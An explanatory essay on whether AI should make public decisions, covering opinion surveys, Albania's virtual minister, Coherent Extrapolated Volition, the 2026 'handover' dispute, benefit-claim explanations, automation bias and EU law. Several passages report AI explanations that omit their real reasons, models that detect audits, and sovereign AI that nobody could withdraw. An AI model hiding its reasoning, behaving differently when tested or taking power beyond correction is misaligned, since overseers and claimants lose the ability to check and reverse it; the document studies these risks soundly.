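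A larger experiment did assign both the outcome and the decision-maker at random. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* summarises this research, in which Yotam Margalit and a colleague hired about 1,500 Americans for paid online work in 2023. Either an algorithm or a named member of staff judged each worker suitable or unsuitable for a task that paid $3 instead of $1. Workers judged by the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort. But several days later, neither being judged by an algorithm nor getting a disappointing outcome had changed workers' views on AI in public policy. Reading experts' comments about AI did shift their views in the direction of the comments. People apparently did not connect a disappointing job with how the government should choose whom to parole, perhaps because losing two dollars was too small a grievance.

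People may also prefer an impartial decision-maker beforehand but be less content with its decisions afterwards. In an experiment on dividing money that pairs of people had earned, Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, tested whether people would prefer an algorithm because of its impartiality. Most participants chose the algorithm, but according to Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* they were happier with human decisions.

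People who depend on benefits are warier of AI than other people. In Dong and colleagues' research, participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Claimants scored about six points lower than non-claimants in both Britain and the United States. On average, Americans would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week the AI saved, and Britons would accept five. But only about a fifth of the Americans were claimants, so the American average mostly reflects the views of people who would not be harmed by a mistake.

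Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI, even in Britain, where the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Claimants predicted non-claimants' views quite well. An official who has never claimed a benefit could therefore design a system in the mistaken belief that claimants want it.

People do not necessarily resent decisions that go against them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) used an AI interviewer to collect people's experiences of policy issues and displayed them alongside a forecast of support for each policy. All 181 participants faced decisions they opposed, but those who explored the display considered the process more legitimate. The AI helped people understand their opponents, so the result is not evidence that they would have accepted a decision made by AI.

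### Whether the answers will last

In *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, people generally preferred human decision-makers even when humans and algorithms were described as equally accurate. The preference came largely from participants who still expected humans to do better in real life, while another group expected algorithms to do better. Some apparent attachment to human judgment may therefore be a belief that humans are more accurate, which good evidence could change.

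The evidence so far gives little support to technologists' common expectation that people will accept AI as they get used to it. Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, found that people with more exposure to algorithmic decisions were more sceptical of them. Experience may put people off, or poorer people may both encounter more algorithms and have more reason for distrust. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of a survey about decisions such as loans, medical diagnoses and prisoners' release, and reports that acceptance fell after chatbots became popular. "AI" may also have meant something different to people by the second wave, so Starke and Lünich's volunteers from 2019 might well answer differently today.

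Opinion also varies by country, though how much depends on the question. In the 2021 poll about parliamentary seats, 69 per cent of people in Britain opposed the idea, as did 56 per cent in the Netherlands and 54 per cent in Germany, according to Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021). Magistro and colleagues asked 17,000 people in 16 wealthy countries about various reasons for governments to use algorithms. About 56 per cent supported most of the reasons, and results were fairly similar across countries. People in different countries may broadly agree about using computers in government offices but disagree about using them in their parliaments, which they trust to very different degrees.

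### Acceptance and the right to decide

All these researchers measured perceived legitimacy, not whether a government is justified in using the system. Starke and Lünich point out that voters might reject an AI system even if it made good decisions fairly and openly. Voters might also accept a system that is unjustified. Australians re-elected the government responsible for Robodebt, but the scheme was unlawful.

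High approval is a weak justification if people would withdraw it once they understood the system, as Wuttke and colleagues' participants tended to do when they read about the risks. It is also weak if it comes mainly from people the system will never judge. Disapproval can also be a poor guide. Starke and Lünich's participants rated the same budget lower when AI had drawn it up, so a government that followed their ratings could reject a useful system only because it was labelled as AI.

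People's reasons may be a better guide than their ratings, because others can examine them. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, one of the most popular explanations was that humans should decide because they are the ones affected, and AI "is not affected at all". At least 45 per cent of every demographic group agreed. Taken literally, this would also disqualify judges, who do not serve the sentences they pass. Its supporters could reply that judges must at least live under the same criminal law as defendants.

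## 2004–2026: Proposals to let advanced AI make public decisions

The people in these surveys mostly judged short descriptions of AI making some public decision, but the proposals differ greatly in how much power they would transfer. AI can advise officials who still decide, as New York's fire models did, or decide routine cases such as housing benefit claims. It can help write regulations and award government contracts, which affects many people at once. A few writers have considered giving an AI general authority to choose which problems to deal with and how.

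### The case for delegation

People often decide badly. "Refugee Roulette" (2007), a study of American asylum rulings by the law professors Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that Colombians in one courthouse had an 88 per cent chance of winning asylum before one judge and 5 per cent before another. A single program would at least give the same answer to the same claim, though it might be as harsh as the second judge.

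Officials can also be corrupt or slow. Someone who awards road contracts can take a bribe, and poor families in Merced County used to wait over a month to learn whether they would get aid. Even honest, quick officials know too little. A minister deciding how high to build a sea wall cannot read every study of the coast, and her advisers will have read only some of them.

Some supporters compare government with driving. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, describes this comparison at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude. By this reasoning, people should drive much less once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Similarly, once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than anyone, it would be irrational, or even unethical, to refuse to give it control.

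People agree that car crashes are bad, so fewer deaths are good evidence for letting machines drive. An asylum court is harder to judge by its results because it rarely learns whether someone it refused was telling the truth. McCarthy's test was similarly hard to apply to sentencing.

### Advice and routine cases

Letting AI advise officials gives it the least power, but can still give it more than anyone intends. Suppose 5,000 people respond to a plan for a new reservoir, and an AI summarizes their letters in two pages for the minister. She sets the goal, and she can reject the advice or stop using the system at any time. But if the summary omits the 40 farmers who would lose their wells, she will not know that they objected.

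In routine cases parliament sets the goal, but the people who turn the law into software make many of the choices, as Bovens and Zouridis found in the Netherlands. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) discuss how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work, could extend this to decisions that used to need an official's discretion. Older expert systems needed a clerk to decide whether a phrase like "severely disabled" applied, whereas modern AI can assess this from the doctor's letter.

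Bullock and colleagues warn that a state with AGI could watch and control people so closely that it became despotic, or that AGI could make private groups so capable that the state lost its legitimacy by comparison. For example, if a tenant's AI can write a 40-page appeal in a minute and the housing office takes six months to answer, the office will look unfit to make decisions. A government therefore also risks its legitimacy if it refuses to use AI.

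### Danaher's objection to algocracy

The philosopher John Danaher made a more general objection in "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016). Algocracy, a word he took from the sociologist A. Aneesh, means rule by algorithms. Danaher thought that for a public decision to be legitimate, the people it binds should be able to take part in making it and understand the reasons for it. If a government relies on algorithms whose reasoning hardly anyone can follow, people can neither contribute to its decisions nor dispute them, so those decisions lose legitimacy even when they are correct.

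Danaher distinguished this problem from secrecy. The Dutch government kept SyRI's risk model secret but could have published it. Even if a government published the billions of numbers inside a modern AI system, a claimant could not learn from them why the system had rejected her claim. Danaher did not recommend simply refusing such systems, because they might make much better decisions. He also doubted that adding human overseers would do much to help people understand the decisions.

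People already accept public decisions they cannot follow, such as a central bank's choice of interest rate. But other economists can check the bank's reasoning and criticise it publicly, so citizens can rely on somebody who understands it. Danaher's objection is strongest where nobody understands the reasoning behind a decision. It would be weaker if AI could reliably give the true reasons for its decisions, and researchers can partly test whether it does.

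### Whether AI would improve government offices

Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, argues in a 2026 essay, "AGI's Bureaucratic Future", that bureaucracy will probably survive powerful AI and may even grow alongside it. He defines bureaucracy as "society's system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding ..." (quoted in Broughel, 2026, *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*). Government offices do this slowly and expensively, and Caputo expects AI to help. He also thinks AI could make them "scrutable", or open to examination. For instance, if a resident asked why the government allowed a factory near her home, an AI could trace the decision through thousands of pages of files.

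Caputo rejects a rival idea, associated with Séb Krier, that personal AI agents could replace shared rules with private bargains. For example, a bar's agent might pay the neighbours' agents for permission to play music after midnight. James Broughel, an economist who studies regulation, agrees that the idea is a fantasy, but thinks Caputo's account of what agencies can do leaves out what they want to do.

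Broughel's main example is the requirement that US agencies invite public comments on draft regulations. When Congress's auditors surveyed 52 government offices, almost all said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. A detailed comment used to take money and expert knowledge to write, so it was a sign that the sender had something at stake and something worth saying. With AI, anyone can produce an expert-sounding comment for almost nothing.

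Broughel compares this to the economist George Akerlof's account of used cars. If buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, they offer a middling price for every car, and the owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, officials who cannot tell informed comments from fabricated ones may discount them all. An engineer who knows that a proposed safety valve will jam in cold weather may then not bother to comment. Floods of fake comments began before modern AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet regulation were fabricated.

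Agencies could also use AI to justify decisions they had made for other reasons, which Broughel calls "scrutability theater". Suppose a minister has promised an industry that she will delay a pollution limit. Before AI, her staff might have spent months writing an analysis to support the delay, and some of them might have objected. An AI could write a 300-page analysis in an afternoon, answering every public comment courteously without mentioning the promise.

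Caputo replies that Congress, courts and the public could themselves use AI to examine agencies, which would give officials a reason to be honest. He accepts that this would probably also need changes in the law. Such scrutiny should help when the overseers want the truth. But Robodebt supports Broughel's argument, because Australian officials had sound legal advice against the scheme and went ahead anyway.

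Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a critic of Soviet computer planning, doubt that AI can take human politics out of government. Their essay *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, treats language models as a means of reorganising relations among people, as markets and bureaucracies are. A model learns from text that many people wrote, so its users are dealing indirectly with those people, even though they seem to be dealing with a machine. If a ministry replaces a hundred clerks with a model, somebody still has to choose the model, write its instructions and decide which complaints deserve an answer, and other people will fight over those choices.

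Farrell and Shalizi also write that language models produce texts which "loosely approximate human reasoning". This description already seems to understate the models' abilities after the year's breakthroughs in mathematics. But the political argument does not depend on it, because people would still disagree about goals however well the models reasoned.

Farrell connects such ideas with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led in 2025 to cut the American government. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, he writes that if officials exist only to carry out the leader's programme, and AGI is close, then AI looks like a providential way to do it. *AI in Government*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, says DOGE planned to use AI to rewrite government rules on a massive scale. It presents this mainly as a way to consolidate power, but adds that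 a different administration could use the same technology for the public's benefit. In both accounts, AI would strengthen whoever already sets the government's goals.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania made the most literal attempt to put a machine in government. Its system, Diella, began in January 2025 as an assistant on the state's online portal, where it helped people find services and obtain documents. The national information agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella would join his cabinet as a minister. He said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders, and promised that the tenders would become completely free of corruption.

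The title had little legal substance. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible for election to parliament, and a program is not eligible. The president's decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. Parliament can therefore question him about it and remove him from office, which formally satisfies Bovens's definition of accountability. Diella also has less independence than an ordinary minister, who can refuse an order or resign.

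In December 2025 a court placed the information agency's director and her deputy under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for diverting public money. The suspicions about the agency's managers are not evidence that Diella chose any winners at all, but they expose a weakness in Rama's promise. Companies can still bribe the person who writes the tender, even if the program is incorruptible. That person could, for example, require twelve years' experience with a product that only one firm has sold, and the program would then have to pick that firm.

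By September 2026 Rama was describing Diella more modestly. In a speech to the United Nations, he called it an "instrument" that Albania had created to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026). In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape the state's decisions. Legally, the prime minister is in charge of Diella. He set its goal and can change or withdraw it, so a bidder who distrusts Rama has little more reason to trust Diella.

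### Coherent Extrapolated Volition and the sovereign

Proposals to give AI general authority concerned AI far more intelligent than any human. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at a small institute that studied such AI, published "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". He assumed that a powerful enough AI would shape the whole future of humanity, and asked what goal its programmers could fairly give it. If they gave it their own values, they would impose them on everyone else, and other groups would have good reason to fight for control of the program.

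Yudkowsky's answer begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is inside. Someone who knows it is in box B helps Fred by handing him that box, since he would have asked for it if he had known. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out, in the same way, what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act only where these improved wishes agreed. If better-informed people would nearly all want to eradicate malaria but would still disagree about banning boxing, the AI would eradicate malaria and leave boxing alone.

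This proposal almost directly answers Wiener's fear of machines that grant wishes literally, because the AI's job is to find out what people should have asked for. The AI would also work out its objective function from people's wishes, so nobody would have to choose weights as Soviet planners did. Because everyone's wishes would count, the programmers would get no special say.

However, a woman who opposes one of the AI's decisions cannot check whether she would support it if she knew more. Isaiah Berlin had warned about this in the 1958 lecture where he described technical questions that machines could settle. He argued that rulers who claim to serve people's "real" selves can ignore what those people actually want, or oppress them. The programmers would still decide how far to extrapolate people's wishes and how much agreement to require. Yudkowsky tried to limit their influence by treating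 his proposal only as a starting point, which the extrapolated wishes could replace. He also suggested that someone might inspect the predicted outcome beforehand and be able to veto it but not edit it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these ideas to a much wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished between an oracle, which answers questions; a genie, which carries out a command and waits for the next; and a sovereign, which has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad, long-term goals by itself. An oracle or a genie gives enormous power to whoever controls it. The builders of a sovereign, though it sounds the most dangerous of these, could in principle give it a goal that favoured nobody, including themselves.

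Bostrom discussed Yudkowsky's proposal as one possible goal for a sovereign. Another was to have it do whatever is morally right, although he noted that morality might require more than people would willingly give. Both approaches leave the details to the AI, on the grounds that it would be better at working them out, but people still have to choose the approach. For Yudkowsky's version, they would also have to decide beforehand whether embryos, people with severe dementia or animals count. They might then have no way to make the sovereign reopen that question, whereas a parliament can reopen it after the next election.

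### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026 these ideas became publicly controversial under the name "handover". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, defines it as humanity ceding control of its future to a godlike AI and living on in comfort. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it. The strongest version she discusses comes from the writer Scott Alexander, who suggests that once people were satisfied an AI was fully aligned, meaning that it shared their values, they could ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists five visions of handover, including "President Claude", "Night Watchman" and "God".

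Support for handover is hard to measure. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of people working on AI safety favour it, and adds that the general public strongly dislikes the idea. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, calls it the industry's "silent consensus". In a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share this view because they think handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good. If he is right, many apparent supporters might prefer something else if they thought it possible.

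On 25 November the news site Axios reported a clash between AI companies over the issue. According to Mills's report, some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay he had described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think it makes sense to reward in people. *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post about that passage, notes that he acknowledged deep uncertainty about it. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

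Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports his view that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Amodei compared the question to old arguments for autocracy. Earlier promoters of government by machine seldom distinguished so clearly between the right to decide and the quality of the decisions.

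Amodei's main complaint was that Axios had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task. His examples of tasks include driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He thought automating more of this work could save lives, but that companies might need to slow or stop it if it threatened severe job losses, or if AI was building its own successors without enough human supervision.

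Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Williams does not believe the denial, partly because other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds it consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Most of the remarks fit Amodei's distinction, since a medical diagnosis is a task. The passage about the economy fits poorly, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but he offered it only as one possibility.

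The distinction is also hard to apply to ordinary administration. A program that calculates one person's pension from beginning to end has completed a task. If it does so for ten million people and settles every unclear point in the law, it has taken over part of the government, though no single case would look like a handover.

Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him. These companies compete, so their executives' statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do. Mowshowitz thinks none of them has a workable alternative to handing over control except not building superintelligence. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep people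 in control by using well-behaved AI to monitor the rest. The proposal would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak does not know a good way to set one.

### Who could take the power back

The proposals for general authority differ most from the earlier projects in how far people could reverse them.

| Proposal | Who sets the goal | Who can change it | Who can withdraw the power |
|---|---|---|---|
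| Soviet network planning (OGAS) | Party leaders | Party leaders | The Politburo, or ministries that refuse to cooperate |
| Project Cybersyn | The elected government, with engineers setting the alerts | The government and its engineers | The government, or managers who stop sending figures |
| AI in government offices (Caputo) | Legislatures and agencies | Legislatures, agencies and courts | Legislatures |
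| Diella | The prime minister | The prime minister | The prime minister or parliament |
| Coherent Extrapolated Volition | Everyone, as the AI extrapolates their wishes | The same extrapolated wishes | Someone with a veto beforehand, then only the extrapolated wishes |
| Bostrom's sovereign | Its builders | Whoever its builders allow | Possibly nobody |

Ordinary citizens had little formal control over the Soviet and Chilean systems, but both depended on thousands of people who could withhold their cooperation. Soviet ministries kept their computers separate, and Chilean managers neglected to send in their figures. They often did this for selfish reasons, but it meant that a better plan was not enough to keep a planner in power.

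AI could remove some of this resistance. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) explains that autocrats need police officers, censors and clerks, who may shirk, leak or conspire. Autocrats therefore tend to choose loyal people over capable ones, and govern badly as a result. AI might let them watch their subordinates more closely or replace them. A dictator who managed this could have competent government without depending on people who might refuse an order.

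Democracies could lose the same protection without intending to. A parliament may keep the legal right to switch off a benefits program, but if the agency dismissed its caseworkers ten years earlier, nobody will be left to pay claimants.

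## Whether explanations, appeals and human review can make AI decisions accountable

A parliament that wants to keep control of an AI system can switch it off, but it can also require the agency to explain each decision, have an official check it and let people appeal. The older benefit systems mostly did these things badly. Modern AI makes some of them easier, though not always more effective.

Suppose Anna, who cleans offices part-time in an EU country, applies for help with her rent. An AI reads her bank statements and tenancy agreement and recommends refusal, and an official approves the recommendation. Anna gets a letter saying that her income is over the limit of €1,500 a month. She earns €1,300, but her brother is also repaying her a loan at €300 a month, and the AI has counted his payments as wages. The last page of her tenancy agreement is missing too, which would be enough for a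 refusal by itself, but the letter does not mention it.

### Plausible reasons and faithful ones

Unlike the Dutch programs that Groothuis audited, a language model can write a different letter for every claimant, but the reason it gives may be convincing without being the real one. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the decision. If Anna read in her letter that the office had counted €300 a month from her brother, that explanation would be faithful even though counting the money was a mistake, and she could use it to get the refusal overturned.

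Suppose the AI had refused her claim mainly because many false claims had come from her street, but gave her income as the reason. She could prove that the €300 was a loan repayment and still be refused again. To find out whether her address had led to the refusal, the office would have to run her claim again with only the address changed. If the AI then approved it, her income had not been the deciding factor.

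Researchers test explanations in much the same way. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which reviews this research, describes the same omission in earlier models.

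These tests use trick cases, so they reveal little about explanations in ordinary ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answers to similar cases. Eighteen models answered questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a case that differed in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it. If explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions from 80 to 86 per cent, errors would fall from 20 to 14 in every 100, a reduction of 30 per cent. The actual reductions ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so every model's explanations contained some information about how it decided.

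In about 6 to 9 per cent of cases with the leading models, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should drive straight on and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Anyone who read only the first explanation would have thought that sex played no part in the choice. Models have improved since these tests, and none of the cases was a benefit claim, so the rate for letters like Anna's could be quite different.

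Officials do not necessarily give the real reasons for their decisions either. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly altered. With an AI, the office can at least rerun Anna's claim hundreds of times with one fact changed, which nobody can do with an official. The office would need to keep the exact version of the model it had used, and to repeat each test because a model's answers vary from run to run. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also warns that asking for an explanation may itself affect the decision.

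### A true reason that does not help

If Anna sorts out the €300 and applies again, the office will still refuse her because of the missing page. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) tested how often AI explanations leave people in this position. The study applied fixed rules, including American rules on food aid, public housing and student aid, and had 20 language models explain the refusals. An explanation passed if changing the facts it cited could reverse the decision. In one failure, a model correctly told a family that they had too many assets for public housing, but did not mention that owning a home also disqualified them.

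| Models | Explanations that passed, when a refusal had several reasons |
|---|---|
| Leading commercial models | 92–99% |
| Larger open models | 44–97% |
| Smaller open models | 23–70% |

When a refusal had four or more independent reasons, even the leading models averaged only 84 per cent. The test was also lenient, because an explanation could pass without telling the applicant what to do. When 13 of the models wrote directly to the applicant, following their advice exactly would have worked in only 8 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

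An office that checks its letters only for accuracy would miss explanations that do not help the people who act on them. Arunkumar V asked three AI models to judge whether the reasons in a sample of explanations were correct. They gave high marks to 84 to 89 per cent, with little difference between explanations that would help and those that would not. When asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, the best of the three models distinguished the two kinds almost perfectly.

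When fixed rules decide a claim, a fairly simple remedy is for the program to list every reason for refusal and the language model to put the list into words. Three small models given the full list passed 95 per cent of the time on average. But if the AI has judged whether someone is "severely disabled", no such list exists, and the office has to rely on the AI's own explanation.

### What reviewers catch

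The official who approved Anna's refusal could have noticed the payments from her brother. Automation bias, the over-reliance on computers that Citron saw among Colorado's caseworkers, makes this less likely. Even a diligent official can develop it. If 95 of every 100 recommendations are right, careful checks will usually find nothing wrong, and approving every recommendation will give the right result 95 per cent of the time. Officials may also trust a program more when they think it simply applies the law. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) identifies this risk in Avola, a benefits system in which caseworkers have the final say.

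Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities that help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult questions about the rules. Some worked alone, and the rest saw suggestions from a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers controlled. On questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, those working alone were right 38 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for those shown a correct suggestion and 18.5 per cent for those shown a wrong one. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on the easier questions, where they cut accuracy by about two-thirds. The caseworkers' opinions of the chatbot had almost no relation to its accuracy.

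By these figures, a chatbot that is right four times in five would raise accuracy on such questions from 38 to about 62 per cent. An agency would have good reason to adopt it, but people whose cases the chatbot got wrong would be worse off than with an unaided caseworker. The caseworkers also ignored a lot of correct advice, scoring only 65 per cent on hard questions even when every suggestion was right.

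This was a quiz, and more than a third of participants failed an attention check. Officials deciding real claims may take more care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that experiments with experts doing their usual work showed much weaker automation bias or none, while the strongest evidence of the bias tended to come from online workers with no stake in the answer.

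Unaided officials also make many mistakes. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, cite an estimate that 44 per cent of American food-stamp refusals are incorrect, though this probably includes faulty procedure as well as wrong results. They built an AI tool for Colorado's unemployment office that suggested questions for claimants and employers, and tested it in a randomised trial on real past cases. The officials who used the tool liked it, and their questions were much better than those in the old files. But officials in the trial who worked without it did just as well and just as quickly, perhaps because everyone took more care in a trial. The agency would have learned little about whether the tool worked by asking only whether staff liked it.

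Careful review takes time. Suppose Anna's office receives 36,000 claims a month and has 30 reviewers, each of whom spends six hours a day on files for 20 days a month. They have 6 minutes per claim, or 9 seconds a page for a 40-page file. If they check only the refusals, say 9,000 a month, they have 24 minutes for each. If a proper check takes 45 minutes, including a phone call to ask Anna about the €300, the office needs 57 reviewers for the refusals alone, nearly twice as many as it has. An office that bought the AI to reduce its staff probably would not hire the extra reviewers.

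### Green's argument about blame

Ben Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people generally cannot provide the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies therefore make a faulty system look safe without correcting it. They also help agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility. If Anna's refusal became a scandal, for example, the head of the agency could blame the official who approved it, even though that official had six minutes for the case and had not chosen the software.

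Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports their form of human oversight. The public would then review the agency's case, and a democratic body would have to approve it. This would put the burden on the people who choose the system and decide how many reviewers to employ. It would help most against systems that are unsuitable from the start, and less against faults that appear later, when the supplier updates the model, unless the agency had to seek approval again.

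His first claim may be too pessimistic for some offices. He cites a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many mistaken risk scores. They had their own information about the families, whereas Anna's reviewer may see only a summary by the same AI that made the mistake. A reviewer needs the original bank statements, enough time to read them, and managers who will not penalise her for often disagreeing with the AI.

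### Appeals when many offices share a model

If the reviewer misses the mistake, Anna can appeal, but the office holds nearly all the evidence. It should have to record the facts the AI used, the document each fact came from, the rule it applied, the version of the model and its instructions, and anything the official changed. If the office cannot produce this record, the refusal should be overturned. Otherwise Anna would have to disprove a calculation she has never seen, as people had to under Robodebt.

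Someone must also be able to reverse the decision. The reviewing official can reverse it before the letter goes out, and a tribunal can afterwards, but neither can usually order the supplier to change the model. AI may make appeals easier to start, and food-stamp applicants interviewed for *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) hoped it would help them understand and contest a refusal. More appeals would expose more mistakes, but only if the office had enough staff to hear them.

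A single successful appeal is less useful when many councils share a model. Suppose 40 councils use the model that misread Anna's bank statements, and each has refused 25 people because a relative was repaying a loan. If Anna wins, 999 people still have the wrong decision. Many will not appeal, and each council will see only a few, seemingly unrelated complaints. Somebody needs the power to collect these complaints, make the supplier correct the fault, and have every council search its records for similar refusals. With good records, finding these refusals could be much faster than finding the mistakes of a thousand different clerks.

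People can often escape one official's mistake by applying elsewhere, but *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains that this gives much less protection when offices share a model, because their errors coincide. Using different models only partly solves the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated employers that each interview a quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been rightly rejected. Even so, an appeals office that used a second company's AI to check the first would get a less independent opinion than it might expect.

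Real harm from shared models has been harder to find. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) identified 42 models that different employers shared, but very few people had applied to two employers using the same one. Benefit claimants may be more exposed, since a claimant could need help with rent, food and medical costs at the same time, and three offices might use the same AI to read her bank statements.

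Governments could also audit a shared model before councils adopt it. However, some models detect when they are being tested, so their audit results are weaker evidence of how they will treat real claims.

### What European law requires now

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Mondaq's *Algorithmic scoring and the CJEU decision on SHUFA* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. A benefits office would normally rely on the third, so a country can let a computer refuse claims like Anna's if its law protects her well enough.

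An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve every recommendation. The 1978 French law had the same weakness, but the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has made it harder to exploit, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks. The German court that referred the case said that a low score led a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The CJEU ruled that such a score is itself an automated decision if lenders give it a determining role (*The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023).

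The case involved private companies, but the same reasoning should apply to a benefits office. If officials spend six minutes on each of the AI's refusals and approve 99 per cent of them, Anna could argue that the AI made the decision. She would need figures on how often officials disagree with the AI, which only the office has.

A second ruling, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), deals with explanations. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer could demand an account of the procedure and principles "actually applied", clear enough to show which of his data the company had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. It might be appropriate to tell him how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information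 is a trade secret must give it to a court or the supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. If the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover the refusal of Anna's claim, a letter that mentions only her income would probably fall short, because it does not show how the office arrived at the figure. A fluent but unfaithful letter would also break the rule, but she would have trouble proving it unless she could rerun her claim.

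The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, treats systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them properly. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, as quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). That awareness is useful, but Anna's reviewer would still have only six minutes.

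These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the stated reason was that the technical standards and the bodies meant to assess the systems were not ready. The deadline for systems that public authorities already use is 2 August 2030, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

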